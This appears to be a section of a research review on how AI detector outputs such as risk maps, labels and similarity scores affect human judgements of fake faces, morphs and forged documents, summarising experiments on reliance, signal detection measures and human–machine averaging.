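Participants most often rated the map "slightly" useful. The group with maps reported relying on the detector more than the group with scores alone, but agreed with it slightly less often (61.1% of the time compared with 62.5%).

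The median participant finished the whole questionnaire in eleven and a half minutes, or at most about 11 seconds per face. That is reasonably close to the pace at a border booth, but the participants were not much like border officers. About 90% were under 35, around 70% were men, and more than half had a technical education.

### Higher accuracy without better reliance

The most recent of the four experiments had a more positive result. *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026), a paper from a workshop on explainable AI, reports an online study in which a representative sample of 381 UK residents judged face images with an AI's advice. Visual explanations significantly increased both their accuracy and their trust in the AI.

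The explanations didn't improve appropriate reliance, however. With the extra information, participants still often accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice.

People became more accurate without getting better at choosing when to follow the detector. This can happen when a detector is usually right and people follow it more often. Suppose a detector is right about 80 of 100 faces, and people follow 70% of its answers, whether right or wrong. They judge 56 of the 80 correctly by following it and 6 of the other 20 correctly by rejecting it, for a total of 62. If a map makes the detector seem more trustworthy and they follow 80% of its answers, they judge 64 of the 80 and 4 of the 20 correctly, for a total of 68.

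Accuracy has risen by six percentage points, but the map has not helped these people tell which of the detector's answers to trust. They now accept 16 of the detector's 20 mistakes instead of 14. An agency could have achieved the same effect by telling them to follow the detector more often.

The benefit also depends entirely on the detector's accuracy. If it were right about only half the faces, as in Brna's experiment, these people would score 50% before and after. If it were wrong more often than right, trusting it more would lower their accuracy. This could happen to an agency whose detector works well on familiar morphs but is then used on morphs made with new software.

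### Faces that ripple when they are fake

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, tried distorting the fake face, which is more dramatic than a coloured overlay. Their software uses a model trained partly on flaws that people had marked. It predicts where a fake video has flaws that people could notice, then exaggerates the movement in those places. A slight wobble along the jaw becomes a large one, and the face ripples and warps as it moves.

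In the first of two studies, 913 people watched short, silent videos of faces and decided whether each was real or fake. About half saw ordinary fakes, and the rest saw fakes with amplified flaws. Josephs and colleagues also varied the viewing conditions, because people outside a laboratory may be rushed, distracted or watching a poor-quality video.

| Viewing conditions | Fakes caught, ordinary | Fakes caught, amplified | Real videos called fake, ordinary group | Real videos called fake, amplified group |
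|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit, half the videos fake | 73% | 95% | 28% | 3% |
| Only one video in five fake | 55% | 95% | 16% | 2% |
| Two seconds per video | 65% | 94% | 28% | 4% |
| Counting digits at the same time | 67% | 93% | 31% | 8% |
| Heavily compressed video | 66% | 93% | 40% | 6% |

These are by far the best results in any of the four experiments, but the display revealed the answer. The researchers knew which videos were fake and amplified only those, so every fake face rippled while the real ones stayed steady. Participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they could work out within a few videos that rippling meant fake.

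The last two columns of the table support this explanation. The second group mistook far fewer real videos for fakes than the first group did, probably because they had learned that a face that doesn't ripple is real.

The second study is a fairer test of the display, because both groups received the same answer in different forms. Each of 298 people watched a video, rated how sure they were that it was real or fake, and then saw the assistant's verdict. One group read a sentence with the model's estimate of whether the video was real or fake. The other group saw the video again, distorted if it was fake and unchanged if it was real. Everyone could then revise their rating. The assistant was always right, but this time nobody told the participants how they were doing.

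Distortion and text worked equally well for fakes that were easy to spot. For fakes of medium and high difficulty, people were more accurate and more confident after seeing the distortion than after reading the text. They also changed their ratings more often, although the average change was about the same size. People seem to be more easily persuaded by seeing a face warp than by reading a sentence.

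Even so, participants with the distorted videos reached a final accuracy of only 64.4%, though everyone could have scored 100% by accepting each verdict. People who were more confident at the start were less likely to revise their ratings, and this had almost nothing to do with how accurate they were. An experienced officer who trusts her own judgment might therefore dismiss a good warning, though the study didn't test experienced officers.

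The software's errors are a more serious concern for an agency. No participant in these studies saw a genuine face ripple. In the earlier example, a detector flags 1,089 travellers, of whom 90 carry forgeries. If software distorted every flagged face, about 11 in 12 of the rippling faces would belong to travellers with genuine documents. The distortion would be just as vivid on those faces, and the officer might find it just as persuasive. A forgery that the detector missed would look steady. Because the method amplifies movement, it would also have to be adapted for passport photos.

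### Why the experiments disagree

| | Boyd and colleagues | Brna | Josephs and colleagues, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the assistant was right | 50% or 60% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of fakes | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Visual aid | Animated class activation map | Grad-CAM++ map | Amplified flaws |
| Verdict shown with the aid | A label, in some groups | Always, as a score | Always, as the presence or absence of distortion |
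| Result compared with a verdict alone | 56% instead of 59–61% | No clear difference overall, perhaps better on the detector's errors | Better than text for medium and difficult fakes |

The first row explains much about these results. Some of them suggest that a visual aid can make people trust the assistant more, as the written reasons in the previous section did. Extra trust helps most if the assistant is always right, doesn't help if it is right half the time, and helps somewhat with most real detectors. This could explain why the distorted videos succeeded and the maps that Boyd and colleagues tested did not, even if neither display helped anyone see a flaw.

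Even with a better detector, people may make poor decisions. In a follow-up with labels but no maps, Boyd and colleagues gave people labels that were right 90% of the time. The people were right only 63% of the time, or 65% when the screen also showed how reliable the labels really were. Nobody has repeated this follow-up with maps, so it is unclear whether the map that failed with a poor detector would have helped with a good one.

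Stakes may matter too. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025), an experiment with 400 people that did not use risk maps, reports that people adjust their dependence on a deepfake detector to the risk they perceive. Volunteers lose nothing if they let a fake through, so a border officer might follow the same flag much more readily than they do, or spend longer looking for a reason to reject it.

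An attribution map only marks a region, while amplification makes the flaw itself larger. This matters because people can look straight at an edit without recognising it. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) treats looking and recognising as separate stages. The study used webcams to track the gaze of 59 people as they judged whether AI had modified everyday scenes. A red patch can help direct an officer's gaze to an edited mouth, but an officer who is already looking there needs help recognising the edit.

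Sometimes there is no visible flaw to find. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes detectors that rely on faint traces even in areas that the editor didn't mean to change. A person who inspected such an area on a faithful map would see nothing wrong, so they might reject a correct warning.

In the same paper, 153 people also judged real and edited images without maps. They recognised 63.8% of the edited images, but only 56.2% when the researchers had restored the original pixels outside the edited area. So people had apparently also been using clues from outside that area. A localisation map that marked the edit perfectly could draw their attention away from those clues, although it would presumably help more than it hurt.

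### How a map can help on errors and leave the average unchanged

Suppose that reviewers judge 100 faces with a detector that is right about 80 of them. A map makes the reviewers more critical. They catch more of the detector's mistakes, but they also reject some of its correct answers:

| | Score alone | Score and map |
|---|---|---|
| 80 faces the detector gets right | 68 judged correctly (85%) | 64 judged correctly (80%) |
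| 20 faces the detector gets wrong | 8 judged correctly (40%) | 12 judged correctly (60%) |
| All 100 faces | 76 judged correctly | 76 judged correctly |

Reviewers followed 12 of the detector's 20 mistakes when they saw the score alone, and 8 when they also saw the map. Researchers who reported only the last row would miss this difference and conclude that the map had no effect.

In general, if the detector is right on a share q of the items, the effect of a map on average accuracy is:

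change = q × (change when the detector is right) + (1 − q) × (change when it is wrong)

In the example this is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 20 = 0 percentage points. The formula also shows why a good detector makes it hard for a map to improve the average. If q is 0.9, each point lost on the detector's correct answers cancels nine points gained on its mistakes.

Brna's results can go into the same formula. Take them at face value, so that the map adds five points on the detector's errors and nothing elsewhere. With the detectors' usual accuracy of about 92.5%, average accuracy would rise by 0.075 × 5, or roughly 0.4 points. Participants in Brna's groups typically differed from their group's average by about 7 points. A standard rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

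people per group ≈ 16 × (spread between people / difference to detect)²

Detecting such a small effect would take 16 × (7 / 0.4)², or about 4,900 people per group. A study with 67 per group would have almost no chance of detecting it. Researchers studying how people handle errors therefore have good reason to include far more errors than a working detector would make.

However, participants may notice how poor the advice is and start to ignore it, which they might not do with a detector that is usually right. A study can reduce this problem by using a more realistic error rate and collecting many more judgements. It should also report participants' accuracy separately for cases where the detector was right and cases where it was wrong, as Brna did. An agency can then put its own detector's accuracy into the formula.

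### When a map could be worth having

Maps look more promising if reviewers see only the items the detector has flagged. In the example of 1,089 flagged travellers, 999 flags are false alarms, so reviewers' ability to reject the detector's mistakes matters much more than it did in the laboratory.

If these reviewers perform as in the last table, with the score alone they would stop about 77 of the 90 travellers with forgeries and clear about 400 of the 999 with genuine documents. With the map, they would stop 72 and clear about 599. Their accuracy on flagged travellers would rise from 44% to 62%, although the same map did not improve average accuracy over 100 faces.

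About 200 fewer travellers would face an unnecessary further check, and four or five more forgeries would get through. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the agency thinks a missed forgery does. The percentages are invented, and reviewers may behave differently when forgeries are rare. In the first study by Josephs and colleagues, people without help caught fewer fakes when only a fifth of the videos were fake, mainly because they were more reluctant to answer "fake".

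A risk map can help reviewers catch a detector's mistakes only if it looks different when the detector is wrong. A reviewer can reject a false alarm if the red patch falls on a shadow, a crease or the edge of a collar. The map doesn't help her do this if the red is always on the mouth, or if software rescales every map to include a bright red spot. An agency could check this cheaply before running a larger trial by showing officers a few hundred flagged photos with their maps and asking only whether each flag is right. If officers do no better with the map than without it, a more attractive colour scheme is unlikely to help.

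People must also be able to recognise the flaw once it is pointed out. This may be why Boyd and colleagues found no benefit even from maps that resembled people's own drawings, though the detector was also poor and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Much of the other research on maps of fake faces measures people's opinions, which are easier to measure. *SNIPPET* (2024) compared four ways of making maps by asking people about the explanations. Most people favoured attention rollout, but those without relevant background knowledge often said the maps weren't enough to help them understand. *LayLens* (2025) combines simplified text with a reconstruction of what the original face may have looked like. Fifteen people tried it on ten manipulated images, and 80% said it had improved their confidence in detecting deepfakes in future. Since all ten images were manipulated, the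 test couldn't show whether these more confident people would also judge genuine faces to be fake.

In November 2026, *Fooling the Mind Twice* still said that controlled experiments were needed to establish the value of detector outputs and explanatory evidence. It asks researchers to measure appropriate reliance, confidence and any bias towards one answer as well as accuracy, and to use material that participants haven't seen before. An experiment on passports would also have to include morphs and test people who examine documents. Godage and colleagues have tested document examiners on morphs, but without giving them maps.

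## How labels and scores change decisions about faces

In the experiments with risk maps, the verdict shown beside the map often seemed to matter more than the map. Researchers have tested verdicts without maps mostly in face matching, using the labels "match" and "mismatch". Two of the studies below used synthetic faces instead, and none used morphs. Almost all the participants were students or volunteers recruited online.

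### How far a label moves people

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces that already had a label on the screen. In one version, the labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. People did worse on pairs with wrong labels, even when they were told to ignore the labels.

A label can also change how alike two faces seem. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of labelled face pairs. Their ratings moved towards the label whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person. Confidence scores have a similar effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a photo of a supposed criminal and three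 candidates with randomly assigned confidence scores. People tended to rate the candidate with the high score as looking most like the criminal. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that labels shifted ratings further when the faces were masked, which suggests that the effect grows when faces are harder to compare.

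To tell whether labels help overall, researchers also need to know how well people do without them. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) had participants judge 84 pairs alone and then 84 more with a system's labels, while a control group judged both sets alone. The network behind the labels had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers changed its labels to wrong ones for the pairs closest to its threshold. This reduced the system's accuracy to 97.6%, and they told participants that figure.

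Accuracy rose from 75% to 83% with the labels and stayed at 75% in the control group. After subtracting the changes in the control group, correct labels raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points on matching pairs and 6 on mismatched pairs. Incorrect labels lowered it by about 10 points on matching pairs and 12 on mismatched pairs, though only four pairs had an incorrect label.

People would have scored 97.6% by copying every label. They fell far short of that because they overruled many correct labels and accepted some wrong ones. In a later experiment, Carragher and Hancock put wrong labels only on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly unaided. Participants still often failed to correct these labels, which are the kind of mistake an officer is supposed to catch.

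### Better discrimination or a shifted criterion

A label may help a reviewer tell impostors from genuine travellers, or it may only make her readier to give one of the two answers. Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each traveller gives the reviewer an impression of mismatch, stronger or weaker, and that she stops anyone whose impression exceeds a limit she has set. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between her average impressions of impostors and of genuine travellers. The criterion, c, describes where she has set the limit:

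d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of impostors she stops, and F is the share of genuine travellers she stops. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5 and 84% becomes 1. Shares below 50% become negative, so 31% becomes −0.5 and 16% becomes −1.

| | Impostors stopped | Genuine travellers stopped | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
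| At first | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| After a shift in criterion | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| After better discrimination | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |

In the second row, the reviewer has become more reluctant to stop anyone. She stops fewer genuine travellers and misses more impostors, but she is no better at telling them apart. In the third row, she tells them apart more accurately.

The labels in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment raised d′ from 1.67 to 2.34, while the criterion changed no more than it did in the control group. People's answers therefore distinguished matching from non-matching faces better. That doesn't mean people got better at comparing faces themselves, because someone who copied every label without looking at the faces would have had a d′ of 3.96.

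The same measures give different results for *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026). Each of 295 people judged 80 faces, half of them synthetic, with guidance that supposedly came from either an AI or other people. The guidance was right half the time. Every face had right guidance for some participants and wrong guidance for others, so the results can't be explained by some faces being harder to judge.

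People agreed with the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces (76%) for which it was right, and on 17.3 of the 40 (43%) for which it was wrong. Someone who never read the guidance would show much the same pattern. Unaided people in an earlier study, which the paper uses as its baseline, were 67% accurate, so they would agree by coincidence with 67% of the right guidance and 33% of the wrong. Compared with that baseline, agreement rose by about nine points when the guidance was right and ten when it was wrong. These figures don't support Pearson and colleagues' conclusion that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful. Overall accuracy with guidance was 66%.

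Pearson and colleagues also report a d′ of 0.90 and a criterion of −0.28, which they interpret as a bias towards answering "real". However, they counted right answers as hits when the guidance was right, and wrong answers as false alarms when the guidance was wrong. In both cases the person agreed with the guidance, so the negative criterion describes a lean towards agreeing, and d′ describes how well people told right guidance from wrong. A person who ignores the guidance and scores 67% has a d′ of 0.88 and a criterion of 0. The guidance therefore apparently shifted the criterion without improving discrimination.

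The baseline is weak because it comes from different people in another study. The paper also reports that people in that study averaged 71% on the faces it selected, and compared with that figure the guidance looks slightly harmful. The gap between right and wrong guidance doesn't depend on the baseline. It appeared even among people who said they hadn't used the guidance, who judged 74% of faces correctly when it was right and 65% when it was wrong. An officer who says she ignores the score on her screen may still be influenced by it.

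### Stated accuracy, rare mismatches and similarity ratings

In the first of their two 2026 papers, Kokje and colleagues tested three changes that an agency could make or might encounter. All three experiments used the same face-matching network, which was about 93% accurate.

The first experiment varied what people believed about the network. Ninety-four participants judged 48 pairs without labels and three more sets of 48 with labels. The same network produced all the labels, but on-screen text attributed those in one set to a system that was 95% accurate, those in another to one that was 70% accurate, and those in the third to one of unknown accuracy.

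People did better with labels than without them, although the improvement with the "70%" system narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). The differences between the three systems were not significant, which is discouraging for an agency that hopes to prevent overreliance by showing a detector's accuracy on the screen.

Participants were 19.3 percentage points less accurate when the label was wrong than when it was right. On the mislabeled pairs, they also did worse than they did on average with no advice. Some of the gap may come from the pairs themselves, because the network mislabeled only 14 pairs, and pairs that are hard for the network may be hard for people too.

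Participants' average accuracy never reached the network's, though some individuals exceeded it. That isn't good evidence that people and the network worked well together, because 30 of the 94 participants exceeded the network's accuracy on the set they judged alone. The same number did so with the "95%" system, 31 with the "70%" system and 40 with the system of unknown accuracy. With 48 pairs in a set, a fairly good reviewer could beat the network by luck.

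In the second experiment, 78 people judged sets in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs were mismatches. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly, but people leaned towards "match" when mismatches were rare. This shift, shown in the second row of the signal detection table, is sensible if nearly everyone is genuine, but it also lets more impostors through. The two sets with rare mismatches contained only four and two mismatched pairs, so the experiment can't measure that increase precisely.

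The third experiment added a similarity percentage to the label for half of each person's pairs. The gain of about one point came entirely from pairs with right labels. Wrong labels still came with a drop of 29.2 points. The percentage didn't help people reject them, even though it tended to be close to the cut-off when the network was wrong. It also made the 75 participants surer of their answers. Kokje and colleagues suggest that the extra number just increased trust in the label.

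Showing a score without a label may work better than showing both. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, 10% of the pairs were mismatches, and one group saw only labels while another saw only similarity scores. According to Kokje and colleagues, the scores alone didn't make people more accurate, but their answers were less biased and varied with the score. People seem to have to think about a score shown alone, but they can treat one next to the word "match" as confirmation.

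### When people hear about false alarms

Agencies that publish only one kind of error may affect how people interpret both "real" and "fake" labels. In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, participants saw 64 faces with labels from two invented detectors. The instructions said that one detector wrongly flagged 3% of real faces and the other 30%, but gave no figure for missed fakes. Both detectors' labels were actually right half the time. Half the participants first read about the harm that deepfakes do. The analysis covers the 390 participants with valid responses.

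| Share of labels that people followed | Said to flag 3% of real faces | Said to flag 30% of real faces |
|---|---|---|
| "Synthetic", no reading | 59% | 53% |
| "Real", no reading | 67% | 74% |
| "Synthetic", after reading | 57% | 63% |
| "Real", after reading | 70% | 72% |

The first two rows make sense. If a detector often flags real faces as fake, its warnings are weaker evidence, and people may assume that any face it passes must be real. That assumption is risky, because a detector that raises many false alarms can also miss many fakes.

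After the reading, people followed warnings from the supposedly worse detector more often. The paper suggests that they preferred too many warnings to too few. But the two groups reported about the same perceived risk afterwards (4.78 out of 7 with the reading and 4.90 without it), so it is hard to attribute the difference to a feeling of risk.

People followed "real" labels more often than "synthetic" ones in every condition. On average, they answered "real" for about 71% of the faces labelled real and 42% of those labelled synthetic, or 56% overall. They may have found reassurance more credible than warnings, or they may have leaned towards answering "real" whatever the label. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every group saw labels.

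Participants also rated their trust in both detectors below the midpoint of the scale, and differences in trust didn't predict how often they followed the labels. People can say they distrust a system and still let it influence them.

### Trust learned from right advice

Experience with a system may matter more than a figure in the instructions. In one of Fysh and Bindemann's experiments, participants completed a round in which every label was right and they learned after each answer whether they had been correct. They then relied more on the labels and made more mistakes when a label was wrong.

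People can also learn how much to rely on a system without such feedback. Carragher and Hancock tested one system that was 93% accurate and another that was 55% accurate, and participants relied more on the better one even when they weren't told these figures. Presumably they could check the system's labels on pairs they found easy. In a later experiment by the same group, reported in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people trusted automation more after using the system.

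Trust in a face-matching system can be reasonable on average and still lead to a mistake on a particular pair of faces. If the system has been right about a thousand travellers in a row, an officer has good reason to expect it to be right about the next one. But that record is weak evidence of how it will handle an impostor who resembles the passport's owner. She may also never find out that she let an impostor through, in which case the mistake won't reduce her trust as it should.

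### Waiting for the reviewer's own answer

A label shown with the faces can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. One remedy is to hide the label until the reviewer has looked at the faces. In their second paper, Kokje and colleagues tried three versions of this with a network that was right on 92.5% of the face pairs. They promised a bonus to the top tenth of participants.

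In the first version, 80 people could request the label by pressing a key, and did so for 27% of the pairs. They were more likely to follow a label they had requested than one that appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. A label they didn't request couldn't mislead them if it was wrong or help them if it was right. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the label was always visible.

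In the second version, 77 people always saw the label and could ask for the similarity percentage. They asked for it on 12% of the pairs with correct labels and 20% of those with wrong ones, so they apparently had some sense of which labels were doubtful. After asking, they followed the label less often. This significantly reduced their accuracy when the label was correct, but did not significantly improve it when the label was wrong. They had been told in the instructions that anything above 60% counted as a match, so confusion about the cut-off is unlikely to explain the result.

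Kokje and colleagues describe a trade-off in which delayed advice can reduce overreliance, but people also reject or miss more correct advice. As with risk maps, the more accurate the system is, the more accuracy people lose by rejecting its answers.

In the third version, 86 people answered first and saw the label only if it contradicted them. They could then change their answer. Per 1,000 pairs, the percentages in the paper work out like this:

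| Before any advice appeared | Pairs | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Person and network both right | 827 | 827 |
| Only the network right | 98 | 58 |
| Only the person right | 56 | 47 |
| Both wrong | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 932 |

The final accuracy of 93.2% was slightly above the network's 92.5%. No other group average in either paper exceeded the network's accuracy. This 93.2% did not differ significantly from the accuracy when the label was visible from the start, which works out at 92.3%.

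The participants also distinguished between right and wrong advice to some extent. They kept 40 wrong answers that they should have given up, but they also kept 47 of the 56 right answers that the network contradicted. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice. So people can also stick to their first answer, which can protect them from the network's mistakes or keep them from benefiting from its help.

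Counting every decision, including those where no label appeared, changes this comparison. When people saw the label from the start, they rejected 56 right labels and accepted 21 wrong ones. When they answered first and saw the label only if they disagreed with it, they rejected 40 right labels and accepted 9 wrong ones. But on another 19 pairs they had already made the same mistake as the network, so 28 of their final answers agreed with a wrong prediction, compared with 21 when they saw the label first. An agency that shows labels only after a disagreement should expect that people will not reconsider these shared mistakes.

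People who answer before seeing the system's label can still end up much less accurate than the system. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people harder pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The faces then disappeared, and participants answered, saw a label and answered again. Accuracy rose from 65.3% for first answers to 78.9% for second answers, well below the system's 92.3%. The labels helped most after the two-second view, when first answers were least accurate.

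Participants were more likely to change their answer to match the label when they were less confident in it. When the label was right, they did so on 30% of the pairs where they had called their first answer a guess, but on only 7% of those where they had answered "definitely". This is sensible up to a point, because "definite" answers were right more often. But about a quarter of "definite" answers were still wrong, and participants rarely corrected them. When the label was wrong, some participants changed correct answers, again most often after guessing.

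### Averaging two independent judgements

In the 1,000-pair example, the person and the network were both wrong on only 19 pairs, so a team that always knew which of them to trust would have scored 98.1%. People reached 93.2% because, when they disagreed with the network, they had to decide which answer was right by looking at the same faces that had caused the disagreement.

A formula can combine the two judgements without asking the person to do this. She gives a probability that the face is fake before seeing the detector's score, the detector gives its own, and the software takes the average:

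combined score = ½ × (person's score + detector's score)

Suppose a fake gets 0.4 from the reviewer and 0.9 from the detector. The average is 0.65, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so averaging corrects her mistake. If a genuine face gets 0.1 from her and 0.7 from the detector, the average is 0.4, and averaging corrects the detector's mistake. This works when the wrong score is closer to 0.5 than the right one. It fails if a badly calibrated detector gives extreme scores whether it is right or wrong, because its wrong scores then outweigh her less certain correct ones.

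Postiglione and colleagues tested this kind of average on two sets of 1,000 videos. They first combined people's ratings of each video, giving more weight to people who had done well on other videos, and did the same for 95 detectors. They then averaged the two results, weighting them equally.

| Accuracy | Standard test videos | Phone videos filmed at home |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people, on average | 74% | 78% |
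| Individual detectors, on average | 61% | 54% |
| People combined | 89% | 93% |
| Detectors combined | 87% | 61% |
| People and detectors combined | 94% | 92% |

On the standard videos, the joint average beat both people and detectors. People mostly erred by accepting fakes and detectors by flagging real videos, so they often made mistakes on different videos. On the phone videos, the detectors were too inaccurate to help. An agency with one officer at a booth would see a smaller gain than the table shows, because about six people rated each video and much of the gain came from pooling their ratings.

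Signal detection theory explains when one person and one machine can beat both alone. If their errors are independent and the formula gives each the best weight, their discrimination combines like this:

combined d′ = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the machine²)

Two judges with a d′ of 1 each reach 1.41 together, which raises accuracy from 69% to 76% if fakes and genuine faces are equally common and neither judge is biased. Adding their judgements partly cancels the random errors, while the real difference between fakes and genuine faces adds up.

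The gain from combining a person's judgment with a system's is smaller if one is much better than the other. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, unaided people had a d′ of 1.67 and the system had a d′ of 3.96. The ideal combination would have a d′ of 4.30 and an accuracy of 98.4%, compared with 97.6% for the system alone. Weighting the two equally would give almost no improvement over the system. Either combination would still do far better than the people who saw the labels, whose d′ was 2.34. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues) has since compared the same data with a series of statistical models of collaboration.

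Averaging a person's judgement with the machine's output works only if she judges before seeing the label. Otherwise the label influences her answer, and the average counts the machine's output twice. A formula also applies the same weights to every case, based on past performance, while a person decides each time how much to trust the advice and often gets this wrong. With a strong algorithm, the average can be very accurate. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues in which combining one trained facial examiner's judgements with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy on the test.

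Morphs may be a hard case for averaging as well as for advice. The officer and a face-matching system are likely to make the same mistake about a morph, so averaging their answers would not correct it. The officer's judgement would have to be combined with the score from a morph detector, which has some chance of being right when the officer is wrong.

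## What has been tested on people who check documents

The results of the experiments on faces may not carry over to a caseworker checking a payslip or a birth certificate. Vinogradov (2026) argues in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that people look at faces every day and develop a feel for what is wrong with one, whereas judging a document takes knowledge of printing methods, materials and security features. A few studies have measured how well people spot forged documents without help, but hardly anyone has measured how much a risk map helps.

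### What people catch without help

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people without forensic training to judge whether photos of the kind that turn up in consumer disputes were real or AI-generated. Each person saw ten of each, and overall they were right 65% of the time. For receipts and lists, they missed 29% of the synthetic photos and called 51% of the real ones synthetic, the highest false alarm rate of any category.

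Participants knew that some images might be fake, and they couldn't zoom in. Taking longer didn't seem to help. The fastest fifth of answers (median 12 seconds) were 72% right, and the slowest fifth (median about two minutes) were 61% right, probably because people spent longer on the hard images.

People can also judge a photo correctly for the wrong reason. In a survey reported in *News authentication and tampered images* (Katsaounidou, Gardikiotis and colleagues, 2020), 120 people judged 16 photos and said where they saw editing. Only ten recognised that a photo of a wall was edited, and their reasons were wrong, such as small differences between two yellow bars. In another photo, 80% noticed a clumsily inserted cat and then apparently stopped looking, since nobody noticed that two cushions had also come from a different picture.

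### Three loan reviewers and 134 forged files

*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) tested people who had done these jobs and checked their reasons as well as their answers. The study started with 47 genuine PDFs belonging to one consenting person, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI agents replaced the name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented applicants, but left every amount, date and balance unchanged. They used a tool that rewrites text inside the PDF, which preserved the issuer's fonts and layout. This produced 134 forged files in three packages.

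Three freelancers with experience in underwriting or loan processing each reviewed one package of files for $25 or $30, about 60 cents a file. They knew the work was for research, but nobody told them that any file was altered. They were to review the files as they usually would, mark each one "clear", "suspicious" or "insufficient information", and explain any concern.

They returned 132 judgements, of which 115 were "clear". Ren and colleagues compared the reasons given for the other 17 with the genuine originals and found that 14, or 10.6% of all judgements, cited something the editing had caused. Twelve of those 14 were marked "suspicious", and the other two were requests for more information.

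All 14 involved numbers that didn't match. The editing had left such mismatches in many files, and the researchers knowingly kept them.

| What the forged file offered | Judgements | Concerns that pointed to the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that disagreed within the file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Numbers that disagreed only with another file | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| No disagreement that the researchers could find | 31 | 0 |

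Nobody found a forgery by its appearance. In seven of the successful cases, the reviewer also said that transactions looked cropped or that the background was inconsistent, but the genuine statements look the same. Reviewers suspected three more files because of a large transfer, zero balances and oddly small amounts, all of which were real.

If the same holds elsewhere, a map of visual flaws would have given these reviewers little to confirm, because an edit inside the PDF may not leave a visible flaw. A display that put the two conflicting account numbers side by side would have been more useful, especially when they were in different files. But the table can't establish that, because the kind of mismatch varied with the kind of document. Tax forms and payroll records made up much of the second row, and credit-card statements made up most of the third.

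The 10.6% is not a detection rate for the profession. With three people and three different packages, nobody can separate a reviewer's skill from the difficulty of the package. Every file was forged, so the study has no false alarm rate. One reviewer submitted a corrected sheet that changed 18 files from "suspicious" to "clear", which shows how easily the labels can change. The first author alone decided which reasons counted as supported, and some of the team work for Scam.ai, a company that develops document-fraud detection. The reviewers also never asked the issuer about a file, which might have exposed more of the forgeries.

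### A system whose results an officer can check

*Visual breeder and travel document authenticator* (Bouma, Melo and colleagues, 2025) describes software built around this kind of consistency check. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, developed it with the Dutch immigration service and the Marechaussee, which guards the country's borders. The software handles passports and "breeder documents", such as birth certificates, which people use to obtain passports.

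The software straightens the scan, recognises the country and document type, finds stamps and signatures, pairs each printed label with its value ("Name" with "De Bruijn"), and reads the text. Then it applies rules to what it has read. The officer can approve each step before the next one runs, or can run them all at once, go straight to the failed rules and trace each failure back to its cause.

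Officers need to be able to trace a score back to the steps that produced it because software misreads documents. In one example, the system reads the amount 1417.3 on a bank statement as 1417.03, which could make a genuine statement fail a rule that checks the sums in that column. An officer who saw only a high score could not discover the error, but one who can open the text-reading step can compare the number with the scan.

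*Authentication of travel and breeder documents* (Bouma, Reuter and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version that showed the outcome of each rule as a colour. For a document issued in 1985, a rule requiring a date before 1980 turns red, a rule requiring a date after 1984 turns green, and a rule that applies only to documents issued after 2020 stays grey. Red here means that a particular stated condition is false, so it is much more informative than red on most attribution maps. The same version could lay a suspect stamp over a similar one from a database and colour the differences. One pair looked almost identical except for the numbers 7 and 68, which differed because the stamps came from different regions. An officer would still have to know which region's stamp belonged on the document.

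Experts write some of the rules, and the 2025 version also proposes rules learned from past documents. It does this in three ways:

- For numbers, it flags any value more than two standard deviations from the average.
- For categories, it flags values that occur unusually rarely. In one example these are weekend days.
- For changes over time, it moves through the documents by date and trains a simple classifier to tell earlier ones from later ones. If the classifier succeeds more than 90% of the time, the format has probably changed, for instance because the issuer adopted a new numbering scheme.

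The officer can revise or reject any of these rules. She will need to, because about 5% of ordinary values lie more than two standard deviations from the average if the values follow a bell curve. A value may also be rare only because a small town issues few certificates. But she can also reject a good rule, and Bouma and colleagues leave a quantitative analysis of the learned rules to future work.

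The researchers measured the performance of some parts of the software, but not whether officers make better decisions with it. The module that tells a real ink stamp from a printed imitation was 96% accurate on one set of documents and 67% on a more varied set. People from the intended user groups tried an earlier version and said that the main workflow was intuitive and that the panel for checking a result should open by itself. Training appeared essential, because users could not understand the advanced functions without it. This feedback is useful for designing the screen, but it belongs with the studies of satisfaction and understanding.

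### The nearest thing to a trial with maps

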